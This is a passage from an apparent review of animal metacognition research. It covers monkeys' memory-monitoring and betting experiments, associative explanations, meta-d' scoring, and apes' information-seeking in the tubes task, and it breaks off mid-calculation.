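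When Hampton reviewed his own experiment eight years later, he concluded that response competition could not explain it, because the monkeys chose before there was any image to touch. He thought behavioural cues unlikely for the same reason, except that a monkey might drift between attentive and inattentive states, remember better when attentive, and recognise its state from its posture or arousal. The trials with no sample complicate this explanation, because the sample itself would have to trigger the attentive state, but they do not exclude it. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely remaining explanation.

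Others were less guarded, including the zoologist Donald Griffin, who had long argued for studying animal consciousness. In a commentary in the same journal, he welcomed the experiment as a contribution to that subject (Griffin, *Animals know more than we used to think*). Hampton had invited this reading by noting at the start of his abstract that people are conscious of some of their memories but not of others that influence what they do.

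### The comparison with forced tests, and the pigeons

Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth introduced forced trials in a pigeon experiment published in 1999. They argued that an animal with metacognition should be more accurate on tests it chooses than on forced tests, which include those it would have declined, while an animal without metacognition should be equally accurate on both. For some years, researchers' standard of proof was that animals declined more often as the task got harder and that the gap between chosen and forced accuracy also widened. As the example of the two invented jays showed, the gap is more informative within a single delay than across several.

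In Inman and Shettleworth's first experiment, pigeons could decline a test while it was in front of them, and Crystal describes the published results as suggesting that pigeons may show signs of metacognition. But when pigeons had to decide before the test appeared, neither that study nor a later one by Jennifer Sutton and Shettleworth (2008) found metacognitive performance. Sutton and Shettleworth used several features of Hampton's design and called their result "memory without awareness". The pigeons could do the matching task, so they had memories to monitor.

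This is roughly what one would expect if the earlier signs came from response competition or hesitation, both of which require the test to be visible. It also suggests that forgetting and liking food are not enough for an animal to pass Hampton's procedure. Hampton later called the evidence from pigeons and dogs relatively weak and that from rats comparatively strong in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (2019). His judgement about rats is generous to Foote and Crystal's noise experiment, given their own doubts about it, though he also cites newer work with rats.

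### A fading trace

Crystal and Foote think that the response-strength model from the sparse/dense task also explains Hampton's data. They replace the scale of densities with a memory trace that weakens over time. The animal's tendency to give a matching response rises and falls with the strength of the trace, while its tendency to decline the test is still constant. The animal declines when the tendency to match is weaker than the tendency to decline.

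A hypothetical example shows how much this can explain. At any given delay, a monkey's memory trace is sometimes strong and sometimes weak. The monkey would pick the right image 90% of the time with a strong trace and 40% of the time with a weak one, but it declines the test whenever the trace is weak.

| Delay | Trials with a strong trace | Right answers on forced tests | Tests declined | Right answers on chosen tests |
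|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| Medium | 50% | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| Long | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The monkey declines more as the delay grows, and its advantage on chosen tests rises from 5 to 25 to 40 percentage points. It meets both parts of the standard within each delay. Crystal and Foote also explain the trials with no sample. On such a trial, the most recent trace comes from the previous trial. By the time of the choice, the trace has faded below the threshold, so the monkey declines.

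The advantage on chosen tests therefore does not show that the monkey has a second-order state. But the model needs the same extra assumption here as it did for the rats. Hampton's monkeys chose between two icons before they could make a matching response, so a strong trace has to strengthen the tendency to touch the icon that leads to the test, which is the same whichever image the monkey remembers. A monkey that does this is using the strength of its memory, which Hampton would call a private cue, to decide whether to take a test.

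Crystal and Foote say that the monkey may be responding to a primary representation, the weak trace, and that nothing in the data requires it to also represent that it does not know. Hampton's broad notion of introspection includes a monkey that merely detects whether a memory is present. The two sides therefore agree on more than their vocabulary suggests, but they still disagree about whether such detection should be called metacognition.

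The pigeons' results are hard to reconcile with the model. Their memories fade too, and declining brought them food, so they should have passed if those two conditions were enough. Crystal replies to this sort of argument that failing to find an ability does not show that a species lacks it, and that a better procedure may reverse the result, as has happened with capuchin monkeys. This is a fair defence of pigeons, but it helps the model less, because the model still has to explain why the same procedure produced the pattern in monkeys but not in pigeons. One possible explanation is that a pigeon's memory trace affects its matching response but not its choice of icon. In that case, the link between the trace and the icon is the interesting part of the monkeys' performance, and the model assumes that link without explaining it.

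### Changing the memory

If strength of memory guides the choice, a monkey should decline more when anything weakens its memory and less when anything strengthens it, even in new situations. Templer (2009), in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, a thesis supervised by Hampton, tested this with cups instead of a computer. An experimenter hid a preferred food under one of four cups, and after a delay the monkey could choose a cup or decline for a guaranteed but less preferred food. All six monkeys had previously learned the task at delays that made them forget some of the time. As a group, they did better when they could decline. They then carried this over to three new conditions, two that weakened memory and one that improved it.

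The improved condition matters because it rules out novelty as a cue. A monkey that declines whenever a trial seems odd will decline more in every new condition, but these monkeys declined more when memory was worse and less when it was better. Templer and Hampton's later paper also reports generalisation in both directions. The drawback of the more natural setting was that the monkeys could decline while the cups were in front of them. Response competition is therefore a possible explanation again, because a monkey that remembers where the food is may simply reach for it.

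*With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain* (Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment that interfered with memory more directly, using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts activity in the brain tissue below it. A rhesus monkey saw images on one side of its visual field, so one hemisphere processed them first. When the researchers disrupted that hemisphere, the monkey recognised fewer images and used the "uncertain" response more often than in the control conditions.

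The monkey opted out more often even though the images were no harder, so neither the stimulus nor the learned value of particular images could have been the cue. But a magnetic pulse makes a click and a tap on the scalp, which a monkey could learn to associate with failure. The most helpful control for this is stimulation of the other hemisphere, which should feel much the same but do less harm to the memory. The monkey could also have used its own hesitation as a cue. And because the pulses hit the hemisphere that was processing the image, the monkey may have been responding to a poor percept instead of a faded memory. The experiment tested only one animal, so it is best treated as a clever supplement to Hampton's.

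In 2015 Benjamin Basile, Hampton and others tested the alternative explanations together. Their monkeys saw either a location on a screen or a photograph, and could then go straight to the memory test or look at the sample again. The researchers derived predictions from seven hypotheses. Six explained the monkeys' choices without memory monitoring, through such things as response competition, rote learning, and cues from the monkey's own behaviour or posture. The results went against all six and supported the seventh, that monkeys look again when their memory is poor. Crystal considers this approach more productive than looking for flaws in associative models, but it doesn't settle his own objection. He and Foote can accept the surviving hypothesis, that the strength of memory guides the choice, while denying that a secondary representation is involved.

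### Remembering which came first

All these experiments test whether the monkey remembers one thing, and the strength of a single memory trace is a good guide to that. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) describes a task where trace strength should be a poor guide. Six monkeys each saw a sequence of five photographs drawn from a pool of 6,000. Two of the five then appeared together, and the monkey had to touch the one it had seen first. This is easy if the two were far apart in the sequence and hard if they were next to each other. A correct answer earned two pellets, and declining the test earned one.

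The monkeys declined more often when the photographs had been close together in the sequence, and they were more accurate on tests they chose. The pair on the screen gave no clue to how far apart the two photographs had been. An onlooker with a written record of the sequence could look this up, but the monkey had to remember it.

Templer and colleagues also checked two common alternative explanations, response competition and hesitation. The monkeys could see the pair while deciding, but touching a photograph had no effect until they had accepted the test, so answering and declining were not in direct competition. Hesitation does not seem to explain the results either. The monkeys took longer to decline (1,565 milliseconds on average) than to accept (1,367), but response times did not vary reliably with the distance between the photographs, while declining did. If the monkeys had declined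 whenever they noticed they were being slow, their declining should not have shown this pattern.

It is less certain that the researchers also ruled out trace strength. A monkey might choose the photograph with the weaker memory trace as the earlier one, and decline the test when the two traces were about equally strong. In previous work with this task, the researchers had paired a photograph from the list with one the monkeys had never seen, which should have had the weakest trace. The monkeys picked the one from the list, so they do not seem to judge order by choosing the weaker trace. To check whether trace strength affected declining, the researchers compared pairs from early in the list with pairs from late in it and found no reliable difference. However, one of the three comparisons came very close to significance (p = 0.051), and six monkeys is a small sample for showing that an effect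 is absent. The experiment makes a single fading trace a much less plausible explanation, but an explanation based on comparing two traces remains possible.

### Before the test or during it

Hampton had his monkeys choose before the test so that cues from the test could not influence their choice. Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, measured the effect of those cues. Eight monkeys did a matching task with four images. In some sessions the icons for accepting and declining appeared before the images, and in others they appeared at the same time. As in the order task, the images did not respond to touch until the monkey had accepted.

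The researchers adjusted how many touches it took to collect the sure reward, to keep the monkeys from always accepting or always declining the test. Because they did this only between sessions, it could change how often a monkey declined overall but not which trials it declined within a session.

The monkeys were more accurate on chosen than on forced tests in both arrangements, and the advantage was larger when they could see the images. Accuracy on forced tests did not differ reliably between the arrangements, so the test was equally difficult in both. The same difference appeared in a second experiment with eleven monkeys, who could look at the sample again instead of declining.

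Brown and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of memory. Before the test, a monkey has only its working memory to go on. Once the images appear, one may also look more familiar than the rest, which gives the monkey a second signal. The monkeys took longer to accept or decline when the images were visible, which is consistent with comparing how familiar each one looked.

The result for choices made before the test is the more secure of the two, because the monkeys still improved their accuracy when familiarity, hesitation between the images and response competition could not guide the choice. Working memory and the attentive state that Hampton worried about remain possible explanations. The extra benefit of choosing during the test could come from familiarity or from the monkeys noticing their own hesitation between the images. Brown and colleagues allow that cues other than memory may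 contribute, and that the longer decisions may reflect a visual search for an image the monkey already had in mind. They suggest recording the monkeys' eye movements, which would help to separate these possibilities.

### What a cue of memory strength would amount to

By elimination, the best explanation for rhesus monkeys' choices before a test is that they respond to the strength of their memory, or to something inside them that varies closely with it. If so, they have privileged access in a modest sense, because they have information about their own state that an outsider could not recover from the same input. A monkey can use such a cue to decline the test, take it or look again, even with images and delays it has never met. It may well have learned to do this by ordinary association, as Brown and colleagues say of their own monkeys.

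Crystal and Foote ask why ordinary matching should not also count as metacognition if responding to an internal state is enough. Matching depends on an internal trace too, and every representation is internal. The reply has to be that the two responses use different properties of the trace. To match, the monkey needs to know what the memory is of, whereas to decide whether to take the test it needs only how strong the memory is. This difference does not amount to a second-order belief, since a system can react to a weak trace without representing it as a memory or as its own. A library catalogue may show "no results" whenever its best match scores below a cut-off, but nobody supposes that it believes it is ignorant. Whether such a cue could still be a simple form of self-knowledge depends on what one thinks self-knowledge requires.

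The cue also does not show whether remembering feels like anything to a monkey. For this reason, Templer avoids the word "consciousness" and writes of "accessible" memories. Brown and colleagues say they cannot tell whether monkeys experience certainty or doubt.

An easier question to study is whether monkeys can monitor some kinds of memory but not others. People can report what they saw this morning but not the grammatical rules they follow when they speak. Hampton proposes looking for a similar divide in monkeys, for example by testing whether they can judge their own performance when they locate an image correctly but fail to report having seen it. If monkeys tended to decline the tests they would have failed for only one kind of memory, their memory would resemble human memory in a way we would have no reason to expect if they were simply declining whenever a memory trace was weak.

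## Betting on an answer

Response competition requires two responses to be available at the same time, such as classifying a box and opting out. When an animal bets after answering, its answer does not compete with the bet, and betting high and betting low are equally easy whatever the answer was.

Betting also gives researchers more data than opting out, because every trial produces both an answer and a bet. Researchers can then count how often high bets follow right and wrong answers. Inman and Shettleworth needed forced trials because they could not learn what an animal would have answered when it opted out. However, Hampton pointed out that an animal in a betting test could bet low whenever it had been slow to answer.

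### Playing for tokens

*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006), a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, reports tests on rhesus macaques that had already learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes the procedure. The monkey does a primary task, such as touching the longest of several lines. Before learning whether it was right, it chooses between two bets. A high bet gains three tokens if the answer was right and loses three if it was wrong, while a low bet always gains one. The monkey gets food when it has collected enough tokens.

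If *p* is the chance that the answer was right, a high bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) tokens on average, or 6*p* − 3. This is more than one token only when *p* is above two-thirds, so to earn the most tokens, a monkey should bet high only when it is fairly sure. The monkeys did bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

Kornell and colleagues then gave the monkeys new tasks, and their bets immediately tracked their accuracy in both another perceptual task and a test of working memory. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* describes the memory test. The monkey saw six pictures, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the one that had been among the six. Nothing it had learned about the lengths of lines could indicate which pictures it would forget, so a monkey that had only learned which stimuli brought little reward would have had to learn this again for the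 pictures.

The monkeys could still have used a cue that the two tasks share, such as how slowly they responded. They tended to bet high after quick responses, but *Neuronal correlates of metacognition in primate frontal cortex* (Middlebrooks, 2011) reports that this relation could not explain all of their betting. They also answered by touching the screen, so they could see and feel their arms move.

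### Betting with the eyes

Middlebrooks and his supervisor, Sommer, designed an experiment to remove such cues. It appears in Middlebrooks's thesis and in their 2011 paper, *Metacognition in Monkeys During an Oculomotor Task*. Two rhesus monkeys, N and S, answered and bet by moving only their eyes. On each trial, a dim spot appeared at one of four places, and then masks appeared at all four. The interval between the spot and the masks ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 milliseconds, and shorter intervals made the spot harder to see. After a further wait, the monkey looked at where it thought the spot had been.

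The monkey then bet by looking at a red or a green target. The targets swapped positions at random, so the monkey could not prepare that eye movement while it was answering. A high bet earned five drops of juice after a right answer, and no juice and a five-second timeout after a wrong one. A low bet earned three drops after a right answer and two after a wrong one. Leaving aside the timeout, a high bet earns more juice on average whenever the monkey is more likely to be right than wrong.

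Middlebrooks and Sommer gave an explicit operational definition, that "a monkey displays metacognition if its bets track its decisions". On average the bets did. From the shortest interval to the longest, the monkeys' accuracy rose from about 30% to about 70%, and the share of high bets rose from about 35% to about 60%. But a monkey that ignored its own answers and simply bet high after long intervals would produce the same averages. The researchers therefore also required the bets to follow the answers from trial to trial within each interval. These are the results for Monkey N at the shortest interval, as shares of 2,207 trials:

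| Monkey N, shortest interval | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answer | 15% | 53% |

This monkey bet high after 72% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones, although the display timing was the same throughout. Middlebrooks and Sommer summarised such tables with the phi correlation, which is 0 if bets are unrelated to accuracy and 1 if they match it perfectly. Over all intervals, phi was 0.48 for Monkey N and 0.74 for Monkey S.

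The monkeys do not seem to have used their speed as a cue in placing their bets. They responded faster when they were right, by about 18 milliseconds for Monkey N and 11 for Monkey S. But among right answers, those followed by high bets were only 4 or 5 milliseconds faster than those followed by low bets, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

Monkey S had to learn to bet well. For nearly two weeks it bet high on about 55% of trials, whatever it had answered. Over the next ten sessions its bets began to follow its answers, and its phi correlation eventually reached about 0.7, as one would expect if an animal can learn by trial and error to use a private cue, as Hampton suggested. Middlebrooks and Sommer think the cue was probably a level of confidence, which they call a weak form of metacognition and say may be entirely unconscious. A stronger form would include details of the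 decision, such as where the monkey thought the spot had been.

### Walking to the dispenser

The monkeys were trained for weeks, so it is hard to know how much of their betting the experimenters created. In *Go When You Know*, Beran, Perdue and colleagues (2015) used a behaviour that needed no training. Three chimpanzees took memory tests on a computer. The researchers varied what the chimpanzees had to remember and for how long, according to UCLA's *Chimpanzees may know when they are right and move to prove it* (2015). After each answer, there was a short delay before a sound indicated whether it was right. If it was, a dispenser some distance away delivered food a few seconds later, and the chimpanzee lost the food if it was not there in time.

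The chimpanzees went to the dispenser more often after right answers than after wrong ones, and they set off before the sound. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* argues that response competition could not have played a part in this, because the animal had already answered and only its sense of whether food was coming could keep it from walking to the dispenser.

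The experiment may detect only that sense. A chimpanzee may set off because it expects food, and expecting a reward is a first-order state. It might also have learned from earlier tests that food usually follows quick answers. The animals are unlikely to have merely learned the values of two betting icons, because there were no icons. But the experimenters had less control over the penalty for a wrong decision than they would have had with tokens, where the number lost is fixed. Walking to the dispenser for nothing may matter more to a tired chimpanzee than to a restless one.

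### Scoring the bets

An animal's bets depend on how well it distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones and on how willing it is to bet high. One way to separate the two is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used for primary tasks.

*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) describes the standard version of the theory. In this model, when an animal has to tell sparse boxes from dense ones, each box produces an internal response, a number that varies from trial to trial even when the box does not. The responses to each kind of box form a bell curve. The two curves have the same width, but dense boxes produce higher responses on average. The animal answers "dense" when the response exceeds a criterion. Its sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

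Researchers calculate d′ from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of dense boxes that the animal calls dense, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sparse boxes that it calls dense. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An animal that calls 84% of the dense boxes and 16% of the sparse ones dense has a d′ of about 2. If it becomes readier to answer "dense", these figures might rise to 93% and 31%, but d′ will still be about 2.

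The same calculation works for bets. A hit is now a high bet on a right answer, and a false alarm is a high bet on a wrong one. Here are two invented animals that each gave 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones:

| | Bold animal | Cautious animal |
|---|---|---|
| High bets on right answers | 120 of 150 (80%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| High bets on wrong answers | 20 of 50 (40%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| All high bets | 140 of 200 (70%) | 82 of 200 (41%) |
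| z(hits) − z(false alarms) | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 | 0 + 1.08 = 1.08 |
| Phi correlation | 0.38 | 0.32 |

By this calculation, the animals have almost the same metacognitive sensitivity (how well a subject's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones). They differ mainly in caution. Someone looking only at the phi correlations might conclude that the bold animal monitors itself better. *How to measure metacognition*, a methodological review, warns against phi for this reason.

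The same review also criticizes the use of z(hits) − z(false alarms) to score bets. The formula assumes that confidence follows a bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. If the theory is correct about the primary task, this cannot be true of the bets. Suppose an unbiased observer is right 75% of the time in a two-choice task and bets using exactly the evidence behind its answers. It will score about 0.7 if it bets high on 80% of its right answers, but about 0.9 if it becomes more cautious and bets high on only 50% of them, though nothing else has changed.

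Maniscalco and Lau proposed meta-d′ in 2012 to solve this problem. The calculation starts with an ideal observer, whose bets use all the evidence behind its answers. For any given d′, the theory predicts which combinations of hits and false alarms this observer would produce as it became more or less cautious. Researchers then find the d′ at which the ideal observer could have produced the animal's bets. That value is meta-d′, a measure of metacognitive sensitivity on the same scale as the d′ of the primary task.

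An animal usually finds it easier to judge its answers when the task is easier, so a high meta-d′ may merely reflect an easy task. Because meta-d′ and d′ share a scale, researchers can correct for this by dividing the first by the second. A ratio of 1 means the bets are as good as the evidence behind the answers allows, while a ratio of 0.7 means 30% of that evidence has been lost by the time the animal bets. A low ratio does not show where the loss occurred. The animal may have a noisy sense of its evidence, or it may keep changing how sure it has to be before it bets high.

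If the two invented animals were doing an unbiased two-choice task, 75% accuracy would give each a d′ of about 1.35. Meta-d′ is about 1.9 for the bold animal and 1.6 for the cautious one, so the ratios of meta-d′ to d′ are about 1.4 and 1.2. The difference is too small to mean much, since the cautious animal's meta-d′ would also be about 1.9 if it had bet high on five wrong answers instead of seven. But both ratios are above 1, so the animals seem to use some information in betting that they did not use in answering. For example, an animal might notice a slip just after making it.

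Researchers have begun to use the ratio with monkeys. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, a study that also involved brain stimulation, four macaques wagered their time and had ratios above zero in both perceptual and memory tasks.

### Confidence as distance from a boundary

The ideal observer that defines a perfect ratio has no second-order states and uses only a single first-order state, its impression of the box. In the model that Maniscalco and Lau describe, it answers "dense" or "sparse" by comparing this impression with a criterion, and sets its confidence by comparing the same impression with further criteria on either side. Confidence is high if the impression is far from the first criterion and low if it is close.

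An egg-grading machine could work this way, sending eggs that weigh more than 60 grams to one tray and lighter ones to another, and switching on a lamp when the reading is within a gram of 60. Because its scale is slightly inaccurate, most of its mistakes will involve eggs close to 60 grams, so the lamp will be on for most of those mistakes. The machine would score very well on meta-d′/d′, but it has no belief about its own weighing. A high score therefore shows that an animal's bets make good use of evidence, but not that the animal represents the evidence as its own or its answer as something that could be mistaken.

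Researchers can still use a score to rule out simpler explanations if they calculate it separately for each level of difficulty. If the jay that responded only to the length of the wait now bet low on the trials it would have declined, its z(hits) − z(false alarms) would be about 0.6 over all trials, which looks fairly good. Within either delay it would be zero, because the jay would be betting at random there. Middlebrooks and Sommer made this kind of comparison, so their positive result means the monkeys used something other than the difficulty set by the experimenter.

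The monkeys also seem to have based their bets on more than the evidence behind their answers. Monkey N's score on z(hits) − z(false alarms) was between 1.3 and 1.4 at every interval, and Monkey S's was between 2.3 and 2.4, although both did only slightly better than chance at the shortest interval. If the bets and answers had drawn on the same evidence, the scores should have risen as the task got easier, because the two would have agreed more closely. Middlebrooks and Sommer take the lack of change as a sign that the bets did not depend on what the monkeys saw. The scores at the shortest interval are also higher than the distance explanation predicts, since a monkey that is nearly guessing has little evidence to bet on.

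Monkey N's results at the shortest interval show the problem more directly. When it bet low, it was right only about 15% of the time, while guessing among the four places should be right 25% of the time. An observer that picks the place its evidence favours, and bases its bet on the same evidence, should never do worse than guessing, even when it is least confident. The result also rules out the possibility that the monkey just bet low whenever it missed the spot and had to guess, which Middlebrooks and Sommer reject on other grounds.

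The monkey must have had some sign that those answers were wrong. Its visual system may have kept processing the spot after it had committed to an eye movement. Or some of its eye movements may have landed somewhere other than where it aimed. The researchers counted any movement that landed away from the spot as wrong, so a monkey that found itself looking at an empty part of the screen would have had a good reason to bet low. Neither explanation requires a second-order state. In the first case, the monkey could bet according to how far the evidence was from a boundary after more had come in. In the second, it could bet according to where its eyes were pointing. But both explanations suggest that the monkeys, unlike the egg machine, could detect errors as well as weak evidence.

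### When confidence goes wrong

Most of the experiments so far test whether confidence follows accuracy. Another approach is to look for cases where it doesn't, and see whether animals and people make the same mistakes. In a 2008 experiment by Rhodes and Castel, people studied words in large or small print and predicted which ones they would remember. They were more confident about the large words, but they remembered both sizes equally well. The large words were easier to read, and the participants seem to have taken this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign that the words would be easy to remember.

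Ferrigno, Nate Kornell and Jessica Cantlon tested monkeys for a similar illusion in 2017. The monkeys matched line drawings from memory and bet either before or after the test. Some drawings were black on white and others pale grey on white. Contrast did not affect the monkeys' accuracy, but they bet high more often on the black drawings. The effect was small but remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy.

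Ferrigno and colleagues (2019) also analyzed other visual features. They used only trials with correct answers, so that differences in accuracy could not explain the bets. The monkeys bet high more often when the drawing was complex or unlike the other drawings in the set, whether they bet before or after the test. When they bet after the test, they bet high less often if the wrong options had looked similar to the right one. These effects held after the researchers accounted for response time.

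Ferrigno and colleagues think the illusion is strong evidence against a purely associative explanation, because the monkeys lost rewards by paying attention to contrast, and an associative learner should maximise its rewards. But associative learning does not always maximise rewards. A monkey may have learned over many trials, or simply by looking at things, that clear pictures are easier to remember. It could then keep betting high on them for some time after an experimenter made clarity useless as a guide. The researchers' own results fit this explanation. Monkeys were more accurate with complex and unusual drawings, so an animal that associated those features with reward would usually have been right.

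The illusion is better evidence about what the bets are based on. If the monkeys had bet only on the strength of their memory, contrast should have made no difference, because they remembered the black and grey drawings equally well. They must also have used a public cue, the drawing's appearance. A researcher who accepts only private cues as evidence of metacognition would have to count this against the monkeys, but the same standard would count against the people who trusted large print. Ferrigno and colleagues make this comparison and note that people who rely on such cues can also reflect on their own thoughts, so the monkeys' use of them does not show that monkeys lack this ability.

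Subias and colleagues interpret the illusion as a sign that monkeys can behave as if their state of knowledge were different from what it is. This separates confidence from memory and so goes beyond the simplest distance model, in which the same evidence determines both. It does not separate first-order states from second-order ones, because the monkey may have been responding to how clear the drawing looked.

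### Monkeys that would not vary their bets

Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, looked again for the fluency illusion. They also looked for another effect known from people, who predict what they will remember more accurately a short time after studying than immediately after. Thirteen capuchin monkeys and five rhesus macaques passed the training. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture for one second and had to find it among four pictures about ten seconds later. It placed its bet before the test, at either the start or the end of the wait. A high bet earned four pellets for a right answer and a 30-second timeout for a wrong one. A low bet earned two pellets for a right answer and a 10-second timeout for a wrong one.

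In the first phase, the monkeys were no more accurate after high bets than after low ones. In the second, the researchers used pictures of two sizes, and the monkeys were slightly more accurate with the large ones (72% against 69%). But 14 of the 16 monkeys still in the experiment now placed the same bet on at least 90% of trials, and 11 of those 14 favored the high bet. The researchers then introduced spiky red shapes that were hard to tell apart. The monkeys kept betting as before, even though their accuracy was 76% with ordinary pictures and only 28% with the shapes, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

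Only one monkey in this last phase, a capuchin called Nala, varied her bets much. She bet high on nearly every trial when she bet at the end of the wait, but on fewer than half when she bet at the start. This would be justified only if her accuracy differed greatly between these conditions, and for the group as a whole the timing made no reliable difference.

These payoffs gave the monkeys only a weak reason to bet low. A high bet never earned fewer pellets than a low one, even after a wrong answer, so its only drawback was the longer timeout. Suppose a trial takes 15 seconds without any timeout, and 30% of trials use the red shapes. A monkey that always bets high would get about 5.6 pellets a minute, and one that bets low only on the shapes would get about 6.2, or 11% more. In Kornell's token game, a monkey lost three tokens for a high bet on a wrong answer, so one that bet carelessly would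 have noticed the penalty sooner.

But weak incentives are not the whole explanation. Two of the monkeys nearly always bet low in the last phase, and by the same calculation this earned them only about 3.9 pellets a minute. The design had also worked in a 2005 study by Shields and colleagues. Beran and Friedlein considered poor motivation unlikely, because timeouts of this length had been effective in their other experiments. They also doubted that the monkeys had failed to learn what the bets meant, because trials with only one bet available reminded them of its consequences throughout the experiment. They suggest that choosing a bet while trying to remember a picture was too demanding, and that the monkeys fell back on a habit. The monkeys were slightly more accurate when they had no choice of bet, as this explanation predicts, but only in the first phase.

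Beran and Friedlein conclude that the monkeys have a metacognitive limitation, at least in this kind of task. Because other experiments had positive results, they do not conclude that monkeys cannot monitor their memory. One of the macaques, Murph, was apparently the same monkey that had opted out so selectively in the sparse/dense task. In the last phase he bet high on at least 97% of trials in every condition.

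The result also provides little evidence against the fluency illusion that Ferrigno and colleagues found, because a monkey that always bets high cannot bet higher on a clear picture. Its bets are the same for right and wrong answers, so none of the formulas can measure how well it could have judged them. *How to measure metacognition* describes a similar problem in a person so modest that they report low confidence in every answer, including the ones they privately know are right.

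## Looking for missing information

The monkeys that bet on their answers first had to learn what the bets meant, and some never used them well. Apes need much less teaching to look for food, and in 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter used this behavior in an experiment now known as the tubes task. An experimenter lays two hollow tubes on a platform, with one end of each pointing at the ape, and puts a piece of fruit into one of them. The ape watches on some trials, but on others a screen blocks its view and the experimenter reaches into both tubes so that his movements don't reveal where the fruit is. He then pushes the platform up to the cage, and the ape gets the fruit only if it touches the correct tube first. Before touching either tube, the ape can bend down and look through them.

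The first experiment tested three chimpanzees and three orangutans. They always chose correctly when they had seen the food go in, and they looked into the tubes more often when they had not. When they had not seen it go in, they were right 83% of the time if they looked before choosing and 45% if they did not, which is no better than guessing. In 2004, Hampton and two colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a version with four tubes. Most of the monkeys chose without looking when they had seen the food go in, and they often looked when they had not.

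In a second experiment, which used three tubes, three of the eleven chimpanzees never looked on a hidden trial, and two others began abruptly, but only after 16 or more such trials. Call and Carpenter took this sudden start as evidence against gradual trial and error, but they could not tell insight from fast associative learning.

Subias and colleagues list the natural setting and the small amount of training among the task's advantages. The experimenter also directly controls what the animal knows, as Hampton did when he left out the sample. The weakness is that the animal can look and choose at the same time, so the two responses may compete.

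### Searching until the food appears

An animal could do well in the tubes task by following a simple rule: take the food if you saw where it went, and otherwise search until you see it. Researchers call this the general search hypothesis, and *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* acknowledges that such a strategy could explain the apes' behaviour without metacognition.

Under this rule, an ape that finds the first tube empty should look into the second before choosing it. Apes usually did. But *Do apes know that they could be wrong?* (Call, 2010) reports that on 17% to 34% of such trials, depending on the species, they chose the other tube without looking into it, and so before seeing any food. They may have reasoned that the food had to be there, or they may just have avoided the empty tube. They chose without looking less often when there were three tubes (14% of the trials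 on which the first two were empty), and children aged about two and a half rarely did so (5%).

Apes also looked when the rule gave them no reason to. They checked on about 35% of the trials on which they had watched the food go in, and the chimpanzees in the three-tube experiment often kept looking after finding the fruit on their first look. Call calls this the passport effect, comparing it to his own habit of checking his bag for his passport before a flight even though he remembers packing it.

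Call tested the rule more directly by letting apes hear the food instead of seeing it. On some hidden trials, the experimenter picked up each tube, covered its ends and shook it, so that the food rattled. An ape that searches until it sees food should look just as often after hearing the rattle. The sixteen apes as a group did not look reliably less often. However, the seven that had passed an earlier test of finding food by its noise did look modestly less often after a rattle, while the nine that had failed that test did not.

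Apes also look for things other than food. *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* found that they looked for tools mainly when they had not already seen them, and looked more when the tools were completely hidden than when they were partly visible. The paper acknowledges that a tool which leads to food may have become rewarding in itself. Subias and colleagues describe a task in which language-trained chimpanzees had to name the item in a closed box. The chimpanzees checked the box first if they did not know what was in it.

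These results count against the explanation that animals stop searching only when they see food. They fit a looser rule, that an animal searches whenever it doesn't have a good idea where the food is. It can get that idea from a rattle or an empty tube as well as from seeing the food. To follow this rule, an animal has to respond to whether it has the information, which is much closer to the metacognitive explanation.

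### Effort, delay and better food

If response competition explains the apes' behaviour, better food should make them look less, because it strengthens the urge to reach for a tube. Call tested this with 21 apes, using grapes as the better food and pieces of orange or carrot as the worse one. The apes looked more often for grapes, whether or not they had seen the food being hidden. In a control test where they could not look, they were equally accurate with both foods, so worse memory for the grapes' location does not explain the extra looking.

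Apes may simply enjoy looking at grapes. Call replies that they would then have looked equally often on watched and hidden trials, but they looked more on hidden ones. Pleasure was therefore not their only reason for looking, though it could still explain the extra looks at grapes. Subias and colleagues are cautious about the result for this reason, and tried to measure the pleasure separately. They gave free-ranging Japanese macaques a single tube containing food that was not immediately within reach. The macaques looked inside even though the food could be in only one place, and looked more when the food was better. But they looked more often with four tubes than with one, and the monkeys that looked unnecessarily most often with four tubes did so least often with one. Enjoying the sight of food seems to play some part, but it does not explain which monkeys checked most.

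Call also made looking harder by angling the tubes, so that an ape had to bend down and to the side and strain to see in. Looking fell by 41% when the apes had watched the food being hidden and by only 12% when they had not. In another experiment, he made the apes wait between 5 and 120 seconds after they had seen the food go in. The longer they waited, the less accurately they chose when they could not look, and the more often they looked when they could. Even after the longest wait, they tended to look first into the tube with the food, so they had not simply forgotten where it was.

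An invented calculation shows how these effects could have the same cause. Suppose that looking guarantees the right choice. The gain from looking is then the chance of choosing wrongly without it, multiplied by the value of the food. The effort of looking reduces that gain by 0.02 when looking is easy and by 0.1 when it is awkward.

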